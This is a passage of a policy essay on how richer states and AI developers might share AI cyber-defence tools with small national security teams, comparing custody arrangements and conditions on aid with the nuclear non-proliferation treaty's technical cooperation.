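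It can use other channels immediately. It can install patches, subscribe to Shadowserver's free reports and download an open-weight model. It can also apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for vetted access, though Anthropic will take its legal environment into account. Once the UN's portal exists, it can list its needs there, and a donor may eventually respond.

The channels open to every state therefore carry data, software and introductions, while few states can use the ones that supply skilled people. This team needs skilled people because it is short of working hours. Even if the country qualified for the Reserve, 75 contractor days, the lowest limit the Council may set for a single request, would supply about 600 hours, a quarter of what the list requires. The Reserve also exists mainly for emergencies. Donor projects can supply people for longer, but they take months or years to start.

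Some governments cannot buy even the ordinary products. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria in January 2025. A hospital in Syria needs to protect its files as much as one in Moldova does, but for now only patches, free reports and open-weight models can reach it.

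Access to frontier models falls far short of need everywhere. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced tools. Existing institutions might close part of the gap by applying for access on behalf of many small users, as in OpenAI's pilot with American local governments, but nobody has yet done this for a group of poorer states.

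### Where to keep the model

Attack and defence skills overlap, but a helper can choose whether to hand over the findings, permission to use the model or the model itself.

*Asymmetry by Design* calls the general idea differential access, meaning that developers deliberately shape who can use advanced hacking abilities so that defenders gain an advantage. Under its three levels, developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to everybody except a few selected defenders. They would also consider how important a defender is and how safely it can use the tool. A small national CSIRT is at a disadvantage under this scheme because it is important to its country but may not be able to protect a powerful model.

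To get round this for the most dangerous abilities, the study suggests that the model's operator, perhaps a government, would keep the model and test other organisations' defences as a service. This is the first of three possible custody arrangements, in which a visiting team, a regional centre or the recipient runs the model.

| Who runs the model | What the recipient gets | How it could become a means of attack | If access ends |
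|---|---|---|---|
| A visiting team | Findings and repairs | Someone steals the list of flaws | The list remains, but new scans stop |
| A regional centre | Findings and shared specialists | A member or a thief uses the centre against another member | A hosted model stops for all members at once |
| The recipient | The model, in practice an open-weight one | The government turns it on others | The copy keeps working but falls behind |

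With a visiting team, the remaining danger is the list of flaws. Suppose 380 of the invented country's 400 flaws are in software written for its own ministries and 20 are in products used around the world. The country needs full details of the 380, and anyone who stole them could use them only against that country. For the other 20, the rule for a zero-day found on a hunt would apply, so the makers would get the details and the host would get only advice on protecting itself.

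A new scan every three months would keep the 12 people fully occupied, because they need ten weeks to clear each scan's list. The usual complaint about visits, that they end, therefore matters less here. The team would still need faster help with attacks under way and with newly published flaws in common products.

A regional centre would suit countries that have only two or three specialists, or no national team. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that lack them, with money from its members and from development programmes. A regional centre for cyber defence could be a much smaller version. A developer would have to check one organisation instead of perhaps twelve governments, and the centre's staff could search the systems of members that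 have nobody to do it.

The centre's members would then have to trust one another, since a centre that can look for flaws in one member's networks can do so in all of them. It would need a rule that it searches a country's systems only at that country's written request, and it would have to keep a record of every search for all members to inspect. It would also be an attractive target, because an intruder could steal several governments' lists of flaws at once. The EU's travelling team has faced similar problems since 2018, though its members already had a common foreign policy.

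If the recipient has its own copy of the model, the model will almost certainly be open-weight, so attackers can download it too. A donor would still add computers and training, which a government could use to hack its neighbours or its critics at home. Donors already take that risk when they supply forensic equipment to police and intelligence services, and they could apply whatever checks they use there.

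The premise therefore holds when the helper shares only findings, and nearly holds when it gives away only what anyone can download. It fails for a restricted model that the recipient could run without supervision. A combination looks best for the 12-person team, which could run an open-weight model on its own machine to read logs that should not leave the building, and ask a helper with a frontier model for a scan every few months.

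### Help that can stop

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. According to Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*, three of them dealt with cyber security: the GFCE, the Freedom Online Coalition and a centre in Europe that helps EU and NATO members counter hybrid threats. ITIF reports that the administration considered such bodies duplicative and inefficient. Cuts in foreign aid had already stopped other projects, and in June the export order ended access to two models in one evening.

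In response to the June order, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced on 16 July that the country would develop its own cyber security model by the end of the year. Washington had lifted the order about two weeks earlier. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that Seoul plans to train existing Korean models on security data. Building a frontier model would be much harder, because the country trails in computing capacity and large-scale training. Other allies, including Japan, Britain, Canada and the EU, are also investing in domestic models, but a country with a 12-person CSIRT can't do the same.

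Dennis and colleagues warn that withdrawing a benefit can leave a recipient more vulnerable than before the help began, if the recipient had made plans around it. Suppose the invented team uses the model to draft repairs and fixes 120 flaws a week, and the developer cuts off access after two weeks. The team has 160 flaws left and must go back to spending 6 hours on each, which takes four more weeks. It finishes in six weeks in total, still sooner than the ten it would have needed alone. It would be worse off only if the government had cut staff because the model was doing so well, or if the analysts had forgotten how to write a repair, and a recipient can guard against both.

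Conditions attached to the help can also cause dependence. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a deal that requires the recipient to use only the provider's cloud services or forbids it to develop competing models. Climate policy offers a precedent. Technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol often came with restrictive intellectual property clauses, and recipients found it harder to adapt the technology to local needs.

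Repairs, open-weight models and trained people can outlast a change of policy, but hosted access may not. Of the institutions, the American hunts have best survived changes of government, probably because the United States gains intelligence from them. The EU's Reserve is based on a regulation, which is harder to abolish than a grant programme, but access for non-EU users depends on a yearly decision.

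Chatham House concluded that aligning with the United States or China, perhaps by offering public data or energy in return for AI capabilities, would not guarantee middle powers access to the best models in a crisis. The June order, which made no exception for allies, supports this conclusion. A plan to share AI defences can withstand a loss of access if it treats hosted access as a bonus and spends most of its money on repairs and people.

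### Limits in return for help

Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to speed up other countries' access to the economic and social gains from AI. Rich states could share the computing power and data needed to build AI, access to finished systems, or some of the profits. They might do it to serve their own foreign policy, to help poorer countries grow, or to let those countries control their own technology.

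The proposed exchange reflects the last of these motives. Dennis and colleagues discuss a "Grand Bargain", in which access to AI's benefits would depend on taking part in international agreements to reduce its risks. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology. A state might give up a risky attempt to catch up if it could count on a share of the benefits anyway.

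Other proposals combine help with limits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, technology transfer with capacity building, and measures to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a trade penalty that could accompany such help. An international organisation would certify states that meet agreed standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest.

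The strictest version is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Its members would limit large training runs, track specialised AI chips and restrict some research, while allowing narrower uses of AI. According to the draft, better defences alone would not be enough, because AI will probably be able to attack some critical systems before anyone has hardened them. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

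Cyber aid offers little precedent for the exchange. NATO, the EU, the United States and Australia do not publicly require states to give up a capability in return for help, and neither did the donors to Costa Rica, though private bargains may exist. The visible returns to donors are information about attackers, political alignment, or influence in a region. At the UN, some governments object even to tying aid to progress on norms they have already accepted, so a demand to renounce part of their technology would meet strong resistance.

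The proposed condition also conflicts with one of the best reasons for helping. Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing defensive cyber tools protects the state that shares them, since attacks spread across borders. They note that the United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit. If helping everyone is in the helper's interest, refusing to help a state that hasn't signed a treaty also harms the helper. That makes the threat to withhold help not very believable, and patches that are already published can't be withheld.

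The offer is also of limited value, because a state can get patches, threat reports and open-weight models without promising anything. By making promises, it would gain only a frontier model's lead over an open one, about four to seven months in AISI's comparison, and any skilled staff who came with the model. China can make offers too. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization whose programme includes sharing technology. NIPP (2026), a critical account from an American think tank, describes the proposal as an attempt to build an institution in which Beijing sets the rules. A government that Washington pressed to accept limits could use the proposal to bargain for better terms.

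Most important, some states would give up almost nothing by making the promise, while others would give up a great deal. Malawi has no frontier developer, so its promise not to train a frontier model would have little effect on AI development worldwide, although it might discourage companies from moving there later. South Korea's promise would matter more, but the June order gave South Korea a reason to refuse.

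Medium-sized economies could also build advanced AI together, as Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can restrict the service or withhold its best abilities, and if they don't, they may fall behind. The summary in Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. These figures support either adopting foreign systems or building together. A country that builds alone would probably fall behind anyway, so it gives up less than it seems by not trying, but the same countries might keep up if they worked together.

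The exchange also faces a moral objection. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to create it. One of its examples is the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Its opposite example is Volvo, which let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free.

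If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right, a state that demands a promise in return for AI defences is setting conditions on something it owes. The claim they defend is to the benefits, which do not automatically include the tool itself. Glasswing's patches partly meet that claim, but only for widely used software. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also concede that one of their five arguments, the one from human rights, loses force once people's basic needs are met. That concession matters less for hospitals and water systems, because attacks on them have put basic needs at risk.

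### What the nuclear treaty offered

The nearest precedent for the exchange is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. *NPT Article IV*, an American account, explains that in return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Almost every country has joined.

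The main channel for this help is the technical cooperation programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects nuclear sites. The programme pays for training, expert visits and equipment for uses such as cancer treatment, pest control and finding groundwater. Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* reports that it reached between 104 and 119 countries a year from 2004 to 2012, about 80 percent of the agency's members, and that most of the members that got nothing were rich. The programme reached about as many countries as have a team in FIRST today, and far more than any cyber scheme that sends experts.

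Reaching so many countries did not cost much, averaging about $403,000 per country per year in 2009 dollars. At that rate, the American grant to Costa Rica's cyber defences would have funded one country for about sixty years. The money came from voluntary contributions, a quarter of them from the United States, so the programme was exposed to changes in American policy.

Sums like these cannot explain why a government would renounce nuclear weapons. States had stronger reasons to sign, such as wanting their neighbours to be bound by the same commitment. An older article in the IAEA's bulletin found that governments had only partly kept their promise to exchange technology. Countries had transferred some technology bilaterally over the previous decade, but on a limited scale and sometimes under ordinary commercial contracts. Apart from the agency's programme, multilateral cooperation had been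 insignificant.

The aid seems to have done better at securing smaller concessions. In the 1990s the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activity. Joining is voluntary and not a condition of aid, but the agency and richer members use aid to encourage it. Getmansky found that countries became more likely to receive aid after they accepted the tougher inspections, and in some cases received more of it. This held only for countries whose policy preferences differed from Washington's, which fits the view that donors use aid to reward states that would not cooperate otherwise.

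Iran is the clearest case. In 2006 the agency refused Iran's request for safety-related help with a research reactor because of concern about the country's weapons ambitions. In 2015 Iran agreed to implement the protocol as part of a wider deal, and afterwards it asked for help again. But sanctions were a much larger part of that deal than technical aid. Getmansky's data also don't include which requests the agency refused, so we can't tell from them how much influence the aid had.

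People have also long argued about whether peaceful nuclear help spreads the means to build weapons. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, called for stronger oversight of this risk in the agency's programme. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) accepts that nuclear energy programmes increase a state's technical ability to build a bomb but finds the link to actual weapons overstated. The risk is harder to contain with AI defences, because finding a flaw is already the first step of an attack, whereas treating cancer with radiation is a long way from making a warhead.

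The treaty also shows what a bargain between unequal states needs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts it with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same review warns that a club of technologically advanced states can deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear treaty does. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) similarly worry that AI sharing led by the United States may concentrate power and do little for recipients' independence.

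A state might still accept limits on frontier AI for its own reasons. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that most middle powers have an interest in stopping anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence, because they would have little control over the result. A government persuaded by this would want the limits with or without AI defences, and the help would at most make the decision easier to justify at home.

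The nuclear programme suggests that helpers could obtain smaller promises in return for AI defences, mainly about how the recipient uses the tool. A recipient could promise to keep the model on a secured machine, report flaws in common software to its makers, use the findings only on its own systems, and let the helper inspect the records. These promises resemble the inspections that technical aid has encouraged, and a country with a 12-person CSIRT could accept them without giving up anything it needs.
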